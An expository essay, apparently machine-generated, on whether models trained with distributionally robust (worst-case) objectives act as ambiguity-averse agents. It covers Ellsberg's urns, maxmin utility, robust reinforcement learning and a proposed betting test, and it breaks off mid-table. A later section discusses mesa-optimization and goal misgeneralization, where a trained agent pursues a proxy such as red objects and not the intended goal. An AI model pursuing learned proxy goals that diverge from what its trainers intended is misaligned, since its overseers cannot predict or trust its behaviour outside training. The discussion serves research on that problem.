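# Whether a Model Trained Under a Worst-Case Objective Acts as an Ambiguity-Averse Agent

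## Worst-case training and the dislike of unknown odds

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a family of methods for making decisions and training machine-learning models when the relevant probabilities are uncertain. An engineer using DRO specifies a set of probability distributions, any of which might be the true one, and looks for the decision or model with the best worst-case performance across the set. Decision theorists use almost the same formula to describe ambiguity aversion, a preference for betting at known odds rather than unknown ones. This similarity raises the question of whether a model trained with DRO is also ambiguity-averse.

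### Ellsberg's urns

A gambler at a roulette wheel does not know where the ball will land, but she can work out the chance of every outcome. Decision theorists call this risk. Someone who has never heard of cricket and has to bet on a match between England and Australia faces ambiguity, because she does not know the chances either. The economist Frank Knight drew a distinction of this kind in 1921, but many later writers doubted that it affected behaviour, since a person with no information about the odds could treat the possibilities as equally likely. Knight himself thought anyone who had to place a bet would do so.

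The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg published his best-known bet in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). It uses two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. One urn holds exactly 50 of each colour, while the other may hold any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A person names a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns and wins 100 dollars if the colour matches. Most people don't care which colour they bet on within either urn, but the majority prefer to draw from the urn with known contents, both when the winning colour is red and when it is black.

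No single probability fits these choices. Let $p$ be the probability that a person assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn. If she prefers to bet on red from the known urn, where the chance is one half, then $p$ must be below one half. If she also prefers the known urn when betting on black, then $1-p$ must be below one half, so $p$ must be above one half. Suspecting a trick does not explain both choices either, because a person who believed that the experimenter had left out the red balls would gladly bet on black from the unknown urn. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, make the same point by swapping the payoffs of two colours while holding the beliefs fixed. One biased guess about the contents can explain avoiding the unknown urn before the swap or after it, but not both times.

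Ellsberg's other urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, yet prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with yellow added as a winning colour to both. Because adding yellow reverses their preference, these people violate the sure-thing principle, the rule of rational choice proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage that a consequence common to two options should not affect the choice between them. Ellsberg asked whether people regarded this as a mistake. Some did, and changed their choices. Others reconsidered in light of the axioms and kept their preferences. By Ellsberg's account, Savage was in this group when Ellsberg last tested him.

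The preference for known odds has a price, too. Ellsberg observed that many subjects still bet on red from the known urn when its mix was 49 red to 51 black, but that as its odds worsened they would at some point switch. He proposed a rule that allows for this. A person has a best estimate of the probabilities and also a range of distributions that she cannot reasonably exclude. She scores each bet by

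$$\rho \cdot \text{est} + (1-\rho)\cdot \text{min},$$

where est is the expected payoff under the best estimate, min is the lowest expected payoff over the range, and $\rho$ is her confidence in the estimate, from 0 to 1. In the three-colour urn, with a win worth 6 units, a best estimate of one third for each colour and $\rho = 1/4$, red scores 2 and black 0.5, while "red or yellow" scores 2.5 and "black or yellow" 4. These are the choices people make. Ellsberg thought that using the minimum alone would throw away whatever evidence the person did have. He was also careful about psychology: as Ellsberg describes them, such people do not expect the worst; they act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate.

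### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the minimum a formal foundation, in a working paper that a journal published in 1989. They treat a bet as an *act* $f$, a function that assigns a result to every possible state of the world (red drawn, black drawn). The value of an act is

$$J(f) = \min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\, dP,$$

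where $u$ measures how much the person values each result and $C$ is a set of probability distributions over the states. In words: compute the act's expected utility under every distribution in $C$, keep the lowest figure, and choose the act whose lowest figure is highest. The rule goes by the name of maxmin expected utility.

Suppose winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, and a person thinks the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. A bet on red is worth 0.3 to her, because in the worst case only 30% of the balls are red. A bet on black is also worth 0.3, because the worst case is then that 70% are red. A bet on either colour from the known urn is worth 0.5, so she prefers the known urn, as in Ellsberg's pattern. This happens because the worst distribution changes with the bet. When $C$ has a single member, every bet is evaluated under the same distribution,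 and the rule is ordinary expected utility.

Taking a pure minimum is not necessarily as pessimistic as Ellsberg feared, because the result depends on how large $C$ is. His own rule is equivalent to taking the minimum over a smaller set, formed by mixing each distribution in the person's range with her best estimate in the proportions $1-\rho$ and $\rho$. The minimum over this set equals Ellsberg's score exactly. In the example above, the share of black balls then runs from 1/12 to 7/12 instead of from 0 to 2/3, and the bet on black scores 6 × 1/12 = 0.5, as Ellsberg found.

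Gilboa and Schmeidler proved a theorem about patterns of preference. They start from a person's ranking of all acts and impose five conditions on it. Three are routine: the ranking is complete and transitive, it has no sudden jumps, and an act at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The fourth, certainty-independence, requires that the preference between two acts stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with an act whose result does not depend on the state. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, requires that a person who is indifferent between two acts like a mixture of them at least as much as either. A mixture can be attractive because it can remove ambiguity. With the unknown urn, someone who flips a fair coin to decide between betting on red and betting on black wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains.

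A ranking meets all five conditions if and only if some utility function and some closed, convex set $C$ represent it by the formula. Unless the person is indifferent among all acts, her ranking fixes $C$ uniquely. $C$ is therefore a feature of her preferences that an observer can recover from her choices, and it need not match any list of possibilities that somebody else has written down. Gilboa and Schmeidler also mention a second interpretation, in which $C$ is the set of distributions that a statistical problem leaves open. The formula then becomes the minimax criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald, who recommended it for cases where the experimenter has no prior distribution. This interpretation is closer to machine learning than the first.

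### Worst-case objectives in machine learning

A classifier is a function $h_\theta$ that assigns a label $y$ to an input $x$, for instance a diagnosis to a scan. Its behaviour depends on parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function $\ell$ measures how bad a given answer is. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on the $n$ examples in the training data:

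$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

The average is a good guide if future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. If they do not, a model with an excellent average may do badly. DRO replaces the average with a worst case. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state the general form for any decision; for a classifier it reads

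$$\min_\theta \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P\left[\ell(h_\theta(X), Y)\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the expected value when cases come from distribution $P$, and "sup" is the largest such value over the ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$, or the limit these values approach if none is largest. The ambiguity set may contain every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data, every distribution with a given mean and variance, or every mixture of several known populations.

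Suppose an engineer has data from two hospitals, with 80 per cent of the cases from the first. Model A has an expected loss of 0.10 at the first hospital and 0.40 at the second, and model B has 0.25 at both. Model A has the lower average loss over the data, at 0.16. But if the ambiguity set contains every mixture of the two hospitals, model A's worst case is a population drawn entirely from the second hospital, where its loss is 0.40. Worst-case training therefore selects model B, whose loss is 0.25 for every mixture.

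The larger the set, the more cautious the procedure. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) describe the two extremes in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. If the set contains only the true distribution, the problem reduces to ordinary optimization of an expected value. If it contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, the problem becomes classical robust optimization, which guards against the worst single outcome and ignores all information about likelihood. The engineer chooses a set between these extremes, often by setting its radius around the training data.

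Reinforcement learning deals with systems that act repeatedly instead of labelling cases. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the standard model. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action. A transition model $P$ gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward, which is just a number, comes with each move. A policy $\pi$ is the rule for choosing actions; it may depend on the whole history so far and may involve chance. The policy's expected return is

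$$R(\pi,P) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning seeks the policy with the highest return under one transition model. The robust version lets the transition model vary. In the formulation of *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it may deviate arbitrarily within a set $\mathcal{U}$ centred on a nominal model, such as a simulator that the engineer only partly trusts. The objective, which *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out for policies with adjustable parameters, is then

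$$\max_\pi \inf_{P \in \mathcal{U}} R(\pi, P),$$

with "inf" for the lowest value.

One of Grand-Clément's small examples is nearly an Ellsberg urn. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise, and the other action has these odds reversed. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. If $p$ can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, a policy that always takes the same action may reach the good state on only 30 per cent of its attempts. A policy that flips a fair coin reaches it on half of them for every value of $p$, and no policy can guarantee more, because at $p=0.5$ every policy gets half. Flipping the coin is therefore optimal under the robust objective, and a person with maxmin preferences would hedge in the same way between the two colours of the unknown urn.

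Set side by side, the rules differ mainly in what they compare.

| Setting | Options compared | What the distributions describe | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | Acts open to a person | States of the world | $\max_f \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$ |
| DRO for a classifier | Parameter settings | Inputs and their correct labels | $\min_\theta \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(h_\theta(X),Y)]$ |
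| Robust reinforcement learning | Policies | Next states after each action | $\max_\pi \inf_{P \in \mathcal{U}} R(\pi,P)$ |

The classifier's rule has the opposite signs only because it uses losses instead of utilities. If a loss of 0.4 counts as a utility of −0.4, minimizing the largest expected loss is the same as maximizing the lowest expected utility. Under all three rules, the value of an option is then its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set for that option, and the best choice is the option with the highest value.

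### Three places for the minimum

Worst-case training and ambiguity aversion share a mathematical form, but this doesn't establish who or what is making the worst-case choice. A minimum over distributions can be part of the designer's reasoning, the training algorithm, or the way the deployed system makes choices.

Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, describe an engineer who builds a diagnostic model from European hospital data without knowing where doctors will eventually use it. If she thinks the doctors are cautious, she may train the model for the worst case on their behalf. The caution comes from the doctors, or from the engineer's assumptions about them, and Singh and colleagues argue that the doctors should decide how much of it to apply. A designer can also choose worst-case training for reasons other than a dislike of unknown odds.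 Kuhn and colleagues explain that optimizing against a single estimated distribution tends to exploit errors in the estimate, and engineers may want protection from that.

The training algorithm contains a minimum in a plainer sense, because it guides its search for parameters by a worst-case score over $\mathcal{P}$ or $\mathcal{U}$. Anyone with the training code can check this.

For the deployed system's own choosing, Grau-Moya and colleagues write down what a minimum would look like. Their ambiguity-averse agent holds a set $\Delta$ of prior beliefs about how the world works. It values each available action $a$ by

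$$Q(a) = \min_{p_\omega \in \Delta} \sum_{m} p_\omega(m) \sum_{o} p_m(o \mid a)\, r(o),$$

where $m$ ranges over possible models of the world, $o$ over the observations that may follow the action, and $r(o)$ is the reward. The agent takes the minimum again for each action when it has a decision to make. Offered one box of marbles with known payoffs and another in which the blue marbles pay an unknown amount, it takes the first. A classifier's parameters or a policy's table of actions need not contain any such calculation, even if a worst case governed the search that produced them.

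The literature on DRO often justifies the method by appealing to human ambiguity aversion. Kuhn and colleagues say that findings in psychology and neuroscience support the worst-case criterion, since many decision-makers have "a low tolerance for distributional ambiguity". They name maxmin expected utility as one of the theoretical underpinnings of DRO. They also cite evidence of ambiguity aversion from financial markets, insurance and auctions, from brain imaging that showed more amygdala activity when people faced unknown odds, and from rhesus macaques choosing between gambles for juice. All of this gives a reason why a decision-maker might want to optimize a worst case, but the evidence is about people and monkeys, not the models that the optimization produces.

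Herbert Scarf, whom Kuhn and colleagues credit with pioneering the worst-case approach in 1958, studied how many newspapers a vendor should order when she knows only the mean and variance of demand. The solution is an order quantity, which makes no choices, so any dislike of unknown odds is the vendor's. A reinforcement-learning policy or a language model, however, selects actions or answers itself, sometimes when the odds are unclear. It could therefore have an attitude toward unknown odds, which its choices between known and unknown odds would reveal. The question is whether a system trained under a worst-case objective always chooses among its own options by their worst cases once deployed.

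## The inference from objective to disposition, and how to test it

The *disposition* of a trained system is how it would choose across a range of decisions, including ones that never came up in training. An attitude toward unknown odds is a disposition that consists in a relation between several choices, so an observer can look for it without knowing how the system works inside. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) assesses decision-makers this way, by whether their choices fit together as a stated standard requires. It assumes nothing about what the agent computes, and it doesn't judge choices by their outcomes, since a sensible bet can lose.

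An *as-if belief* is a single probability model that would lead an expected-utility maximizer to behave as the system does. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds that no as-if belief can explain.

Worst-case training could also produce traits that only resemble ambiguity aversion. A forecaster who always overstates the chance of rain is pessimistic, but she holds a single belief about the weather, and it makes her keen to bet on rain. Someone who turns down a fair coin toss for 1,000 dollars is averse to risk rather than ambiguity, because he knows the odds. A diagnostic model that is equally accurate at two hospitals performs well when the patients change, but its accuracy doesn't show what it would choose if given a choice.

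### Perceived ambiguity and attitude

How strongly an agent reacts to unknown odds depends on how much ambiguity it perceives and on its attitude to that ambiguity. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2026) represents perception by a probability distribution over the possible odds and attitude by a separate parameter. Its axioms require that attitude make no difference when the agent is sure of the odds. For a fixed attitude, a bet must also not become more attractive to the agent when its beliefs about the odds spread out further around the same average.

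They then construct an ambiguity set from perception and attitude together, and the agent values each bet by its worst case over that set. Take an urn of red and black balls, and an agent who considers every share of red from 0 to 1 equally likely. The attitude parameter $\beta$ runs from 0, which is neutral, up to but not including 1. The set of probabilities for red is

$$\left[\frac{1-\beta}{2},\ \frac{1+\beta}{2}\right].$$

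With $\beta = 0$ the set contains only one half, and the agent bets as if the odds were even. With $\beta = 0.4$ the set runs from 0.3 to 0.7. The lower end, 0.3, is the average of the lowest 60 per cent of the shares the agent considers possible (0 to 0.6).

A different agent can have the same interval. Suppose she has ruled out shares below 0.2 and above 0.8, considers the rest equally likely, and has $\beta = 2/3$. The lowest third of her possible shares runs from 0.2 to 0.4 and averages 0.3, so by symmetry the upper end of her interval is 0.7. She perceives less ambiguity than the first agent and dislikes it more, yet the two would value every bet on this urn identically. The width of an ambiguity set is therefore a poor measure of attitude. The width also shrinks as evidence comes in. After ten draws split evenly between the colours, an agent who started with no idea of the share has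 beliefs concentrated near one half, and she will bet more freely with the same $\beta$.

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) reports that Einhorn and Hogarth made a similar division in 1985, with one parameter for the amount of ambiguity and another for the individual's attitude to it. The two are hard to tell apart from people's choices. Experiments by Baillon and Placido found that people tend to become less ambiguity-averse as they become better off. Ozbek (2026) points out in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* that such people might be more tolerant of the same ambiguity, see the odds differently, or both.

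Ozbek separates these explanations with different comparisons of bets. He supposes that the agent sorts the possible outcomes into groups, each with its own probability model. To recover the agent's beliefs within a group, he moves a little payoff between outcomes in that group and finds the exchange rate at which the agent is indifferent. Compensating a loss in one group with a gain in another recovers the weight the agent puts on each group, together with its attitude. *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026) warns that, in its own simpler model, a change in the recovered weights could reflect perception, attitude or both, and that telling which would take further assumptions about behaviour.

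A simple betting test cannot do all of this, but it can keep the stakes constant and give every agent the same information about the urn, so that differences in what the agents know are not mistaken for differences in attitude.

### The three-ticket test

An urn holds 10 balls. Between 3 and 7 of them are red and the rest are black, and the agent knows nothing more about the contents. A second urn holds exactly 5 of each. The agent receives three offers:

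- a ticket that pays 10 if a ball from the unknown urn is red;
- a ticket that pays 10 if a ball from the unknown urn is black;
- a ticket that pays 10 if a ball from the 5–5 urn is red.

The agent chooses separately between each ticket and a sure payment of 4. It never holds the red and black tickets together, because the pair would pay 10 whichever ball was drawn.

If a maxmin agent's ambiguity set covers the full range from 3 to 7, the agent values the red and black tickets at their worst cases, 3 each. So it refuses both and takes the sure 4. But it accepts the ticket on the 5–5 urn, which is worth 5.

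No expected-utility agent makes these choices. Let $u$ be any utility function and $p$ any single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. The expected utilities of the red, black and known-odds tickets are

$$R = p\,u(10) + (1-p)\,u(0),$$
$$B = (1-p)\,u(10) + p\,u(0),$$
$$K = \tfrac12 u(10) + \tfrac12 u(0).$$

Adding the first two lines gives $R + B = u(10) + u(0) = 2K$, so $K$ is the average of $R$ and $B$, and at least one of them is no smaller than $K$. If the agent strictly prefers the known-odds ticket to the sure payment, then $K > u(4)$, so at least one of $R$ and $B$ is also above $u(4)$, and the agent must accept the corresponding ticket. This holds for every $u$ and every $p$, so no degree of risk aversion or pessimism changes the result.

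It does assume that $u$ and $p$ stay the same from one offer to the next. An agent might suspect that a seller of red tickets has stocked the urn with black balls, and that a seller of black tickets has stocked it with red ones. An expected-utility agent whose beliefs shift this way could refuse both tickets. The tester can prevent this shift by filling the urn first and announcing all three offers together.

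Each number in the table is the sure amount that one of four kinds of agent considers exactly as good as the ticket.

| Agent | Red, unknown urn | Black, unknown urn | Red, 5–5 urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, colours equally likely | 5, accepts | 5, accepts | 5, accepts |
| Risk-averse ($u(x)=\sqrt{x}$), colours equally likely | 2.5, refuses | 2.5, refuses | 2.5, refuses |
| Single pessimistic belief (3 red balls) | 3, refuses | 7, accepts | 5, accepts |
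| Ambiguity-averse (maxmin over 3 to 7) | 3, refuses | 3, refuses | 5, accepts |

The known-odds ticket detects risk aversion. The risk-averse agent in the table refuses both tickets on the unknown urn, but it also refuses the one on the 5–5 urn. A slightly risk-averse agent would accept all three. When an agent refuses the known-odds ticket, the tester should lower the sure payment until the agent accepts it, then offer the other two again. At a sure payment of 2, the risk-averse agent in the table accepts all three tickets. A maxmin agent with the same square-root utility still refuses both unknown tickets, because it values each at 0.9.

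The sure payment also determines how mild an aversion the test can detect. An agent that is told "3 to 7" but considers the extremes unlikely might act on a range of 0.42 to 0.58. It would value each unknown ticket at 4.2, so it would accept both when the sure payment is 4. At 4.5 it would refuse both but still accept the ticket with known odds. Accepting every ticket at a single sure payment therefore doesn't prove that an agent is neutral.

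Finally, a machine that always takes the sure payment earns 4 whatever the urn contains, which beats the worst case of either unknown ticket. It therefore does well by the standards of robust performance. But it also refuses the 5–5 urn at every price, so it has no preference for known odds.

### Why single choices are not enough

An agent that refuses the red ticket may be ambiguity-averse, or it may think that only 3 balls are red. Refusing the black ticket too rules out the second explanation, but the agent could still be risk-averse. Grau-Moya and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their boxes of marbles, because a risk-averse agent with a prior over the unknown payoffs and an ambiguity-averse agent both avoid the box with missing information. The two can be told apart by offering a choice between a sure payoff and a gamble with known odds and the same average. The risk-averse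 agent takes the sure payoff, while the ambiguity-averse agent, which is risk-neutral in their example, is indifferent.

*An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022) cites a theorem of Lo's that a single choice cannot reveal a violation of Savage's axioms unless the observer assumes something about the person's preferences. The paper's own design gets two comparisons from one choice. A subject bets on white from an urn with 49 white balls out of 100, or on green or yellow from an urn of 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportion. If the subject believes the stated 49 per cent, no single belief about the other urn justifies picking white, since at least one of green and yellow must have a chance of 50 per cent or more.

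The missing ball matters because, with an even 50–50 urn, a person who considers green and yellow equally likely has nothing to gain or lose by picking the known urn, and she may pick it out of habit or because it came first. If a tester only asks which urn she would rather bet on, her answer looks the same as ambiguity aversion. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance*, Einhorn and Hogarth reduced the problem by letting people answer "indifferent", and many still preferred the known urn. The urn test in *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (2019) allowed only two answers, so indifferent subjects had to pick an urn anyway. Lowering the expected payoff of the known option does more than adding an "indifferent" answer, because the agent then has to give something up to choose it. In the three-ticket test, an agent that thinks the colours equally likely and cares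 only about expected value gives up 1 each time it takes the sure 4.

Real choices are also noisy. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided money among three assets at varying prices. Each asset paid off in a different state. One state had a known probability of one third, and the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to two thirds. Someone might buy more of the known-odds asset than of either other asset, even though one of the others was cheaper, and do so again after the prices of the two uncertain assets were swapped. As with Ellsberg's urns, no single assignment of probabilities can explain both choices, but maxmin preferences can.

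Only 20 of the 154 people made choices that any well-behaved utility function could fit perfectly, and nobody's choices perfectly fitted expected utility with equal probabilities. Dembo and colleagues therefore measured how far each person's choices were from each theory. The choices of 42.9 per cent were closer to a rule that weighs the worst case against the best case, while those of 44.8 per cent were closer to having one fixed probability for each state. Given this much error and variety among people, a tester should repeat the offers to a model many times, swapping the colours and the order, before drawing a conclusion.

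Even a clear pattern of choices does not prove that an agent follows the maxmin formula. Kuzmics and colleagues told 27 subjects that they would see two draws, with replacement, from the unknown urn before their bet took effect, and asked them to choose a bet in advance for each possible result. Seventeen chose the known urn for both mixed results, green then yellow and yellow then green. These results are equally likely, so betting on green from the unknown urn after one and on yellow after the other wins half the time on average, whatever the urn contains, while the known urn wins 49 per cent of the time. Choosing the known urn in both cases is worse under nearly every distribution and better under none, so a maxmin agent wouldn't do it. Yet 15 of the 17 said they would also have picked the known urn without any draws, as in Ellsberg's experiment. This small sample suggests that many people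 who prefer known odds do so for reasons that the formula doesn't capture. Refusing both unknown tickets and accepting the known one is therefore evidence of ambiguity aversion, but weaker evidence that the agent takes a minimum over distributions.

### Five premises

Someone who infers from a worst-case objective that the trained model is ambiguity-averse relies on five premises:

1. The objective expresses ambiguity aversion and nothing else.
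2. Training on it yields a different model from ordinary training.
3. The model makes choices.
4. The best policy under the objective chooses in each decision as a maxmin agent would.
5. The pattern carries over to new decisions.

Premise 1 is about what the worst-case objective means. If the same objective also describes an agent who knows the odds and dislikes risk, it doesn't determine whether a model trained on it would acquire ambiguity aversion or risk aversion. Premise 2 is about what training produces, which we can test by training one model on the worst-case objective and another on an ordinary one, then comparing their outputs. If the outputs are the same, the worst-case objective has added no attitude that ordinary training lacks.

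Whether premise 3 holds depends on the kind of system. A program that labels scans has no ticket to accept or refuse unless someone connects its labels to a decision, and then the attitude toward ambiguity may come from that person. Premise 4 is a mathematical question. A worst-case objective gives a whole policy one score, while the maxmin agent in the three-ticket test works out a new worst case for each ticket. Whether the policy with the best score makes the same choices as that agent depends on how the objective combines the decisions.

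The inference requires all five premises. If one fails, the model could still be ambiguity-averse for another reason, such as what it learned from its data, but the worst-case objective would not be the explanation. The three-ticket test most directly tests premise 5, provided that the bets are unlike those in training.

### Training objectives and learned objectives

Premise 5 is one case of a general question in machine learning about how much the quantity that training optimizes reveals about what the trained system will do outside training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system has been optimized to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. They call the criterion that the training algorithm uses to select among models the *base objective*. A trained network may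 also run its own search, comparing possible plans or outputs by some internal criterion, which they call a *mesa-objective*. Many networks run no such search, just as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer chose its shape for that purpose, without searching for ways to do so.

Hubinger and colleagues also define a *behavioural objective*, the goal that an ideal observer would infer from everything the system does. The three-ticket test concerns this objective because it examines choices, not their causes. Causes still matter for prediction, however. After training ends, the system's outputs depend on its trained parameters, and the base objective has no further influence. *Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong essay, draws a similar distinction between the measure of success that shapes an agent during training and the states that the agent aims for when it acts. If an agent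 stops learning at deployment, the measure of success no longer shapes it, but the agent still aims for those states.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that learns to reach doors in a maze where every door is red. Seeking doors and seeking red things earn the same reward in that maze, so we can't tell from the agent's training score whether it will go to the doors or the red objects in a new maze with blue doors.

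Suppose that in training, urns with unknown contents are always grey, urns with known contents are always white, and the best response is to refuse every ticket on a grey urn. An agent that weighs worst cases and an agent that avoids grey urns would get the same score. A tester could tell them apart by painting an unknown urn white, because only the agent that weighs worst cases would still refuse the ticket.

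Turner (2022) goes further in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He discusses reinforcement learning that uses reward to adjust a policy's parameters directly, making well-rewarded actions more likely, and argues that nothing about this process requires the policy to aim at reward. He expects such policies to mainly pursue things that accompanied reward in training, such as putting trash away. He answers the objection that training selects for agents with high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies high reward. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness but produced people who often decide not to have children. He says a similar lesson applies to the loss signals of ordinary training.

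This argument removes a presumption but leaves the outcome open. As Hubinger and colleagues say, an agent that learned to reach red doors might still go to blue ones in the new maze. Turner also names conditions under which a policy would be optimal for its reward. The value iteration algorithm keeps a table with an entry for every state and passes information about future rewards back through the table until the entries settle. The resulting policy is optimal in every state in the table. Turner thinks that real-world agents will never explore thoroughly enough for such guarantees to apply. In a small robust decision problem, however, an engineer can fill in the whole table. The policy then covers every decision in the problem, and for those decisions premise 5 adds nothing to premise 4.

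Others think the exceptions are common. Gwern has argued that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question that asks for proofs or experiments. A programmer can also give the training objective directly to a system designed to search through possible plans. Turner allows that training on many different tasks could favour general habits of seeking reward, because every task reinforces them, while a habit that suits one task is reinforced only by that task. By the same reasoning, an agent that has met unknown odds in thousands of forms has less opportunity to rely on a cue such as the colour of an urn.

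An attitude might also carry over more easily than a goal, since a system can have one without representing its objective. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe agents with memory that were trained for high average reward on many related tasks and came to act as if they held probabilistic beliefs and updated them correctly. The agents don't need to compute those beliefs explicitly. If ordinary training can make an agent choose like a Bayesian, worst-case training might make one choose like a maxmin agent, even if its network never computes a minimum.

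But the same work shows that such a pattern can depend heavily on experience. To make agents sensitive to ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained them on some unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones, again for average reward. By their account, an agent trained this way becomes cautious if the unfamiliar situations gave low rewards and bold if they gave high rewards.

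## One objective, several readings: ambiguity aversion, risk aversion and regularization

A few lines of algebra turn several widely used worst-case objectives into formulas with no ambiguity set. Some describe a person who knows the odds and dislikes risk, and others are ordinary training with a penalty added. For these objectives, Premise 1 of the inference, that a worst-case objective expresses ambiguity aversion and nothing else, is false.

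### Penalizing distant distributions

The worst cases so far have ranged over a fixed set of distributions. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a softer version in 2001, for someone who has a best guess $p$ about the probabilities but doesn't fully trust it. She considers every distribution $q$, but adds a penalty that grows as $q$ moves away from $p$. Economists call these multiplier preferences, and Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, worked out which patterns of choice they imply. The value of a gamble with payoff $X$ is

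$$V(X) = \min_q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_q[X] + \theta\, \mathrm{KL}(q\|p) \right\}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_\omega q(\omega)\ln\frac{q(\omega)}{p(\omega)}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. $\theta$ measures her trust in $p$. When $\theta$ is very large, departures from $p$ are penalized so heavily that $V$ is close to the plain expected payoff. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) classifies penalized worst cases of this kind, along with maxmin expected utility, as ambiguity-averse preferences.

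The same value has a second formula:

$$V(X) = -\theta \ln \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-X/\theta}\right].$$

Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, gives a short proof. Let $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-X/\theta}]$, and let $q^*(\omega) = p(\omega)e^{-X(\omega)/\theta}/Z$, a distribution that shifts probability from high payoffs to low ones. Taking logarithms gives $X = -\theta\ln Z - \theta\ln(q^*/p)$ in every state. With this in place of $X$, the expression inside the minimum becomes

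$$-\theta \ln Z + \theta\, \mathrm{KL}(q\|q^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is smallest, at zero, when $q = q^*$. The minimum is therefore $-\theta\ln Z$.

For an even chance of winning 100 or nothing, with $\theta = 100$, the worst-case distribution $q^*$ puts a probability of about 0.27 on winning. The expected payoff under $q^*$ is 26.9 and the penalty is 11.1, for a total of 38. The second formula also gives 38, since $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-X/100}]$ is about 0.684 and $-100\ln 0.684$ is 38.

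But the second formula contains no minimum and no distribution other than $p$. It gives the certainty equivalent (the sure amount exactly as good as the gamble) for someone who is certain that the odds are even and whose utility is $-e^{-X/100}$. She has constant absolute risk aversion of 0.01, meaning that adding the same sum to all her payoffs never changes her choices. She would sell the gamble for 38, and so would the agent who suspects that the coin is bent.

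### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Risk managers use it for portfolios whose average return looks safe but whose bad years are very bad. Nothing in this definition requires the odds to be unknown. For losses $L$, however, CVaR also equals a worst case over distributions:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \max_q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_q[L] \;:\; q(\omega) \le \frac{p(\omega)}{\alpha} \text{ for every } \omega \right\}.$$

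The condition caps how far $q$ can raise the probability of any outcome. The expected loss is largest when $q$ raises the probability of the largest loss to the cap, then does the same for the next largest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. All the weight is then on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes.

Suppose a classifier has losses of 0.9 and 0.7 on two of its ten training examples and 0.1 on each of the others. The average loss is 0.24. With $\alpha = 0.2$, no example can have a weight above 0.5, so the worst-case distribution puts half its weight on each of the two hard examples. The worst-case loss is therefore 0.8, the average over the worst fifth of the examples. An engineer who minimizes this loss could be guarding against a change in the mix of cases, or she could be sure of the mix and want to avoid large errors.

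The same two readings are possible whenever the ambiguity set limits only the ratio of $q$ to $p$, because the worst case then depends only on how likely each payoff is under $p$. A person who knew that $p$ was correct could rank gambles the same way. For a penalized objective, Strzalecki proved that such a person maximizes expected utility only if the penalty is a multiple of KL divergence. With another measure of distance, the person still dislikes risk, but in a way that expected utility can't represent.

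### Which odds are in doubt

The two readings differ in whether the decision-maker knows the reference odds. An observer can't tell the two readings apart from bets on the unknown urn alone because, as Strzalecki notes, multiplier preferences produce the same choices over such bets as expected utility. The observer also needs a bet with known odds, like the third ticket in the three-ticket test.

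The table gives the certainty equivalents of those tickets under five rules. The sure payment is 4, as before, and the reference odds are even for every ticket.

| Rule | Red, unknown urn | Black, unknown urn | Red, 5–5 urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty with $\theta = 10$, unknown urn only | 3.8, refuses | 3.8, refuses | 5, accepts |
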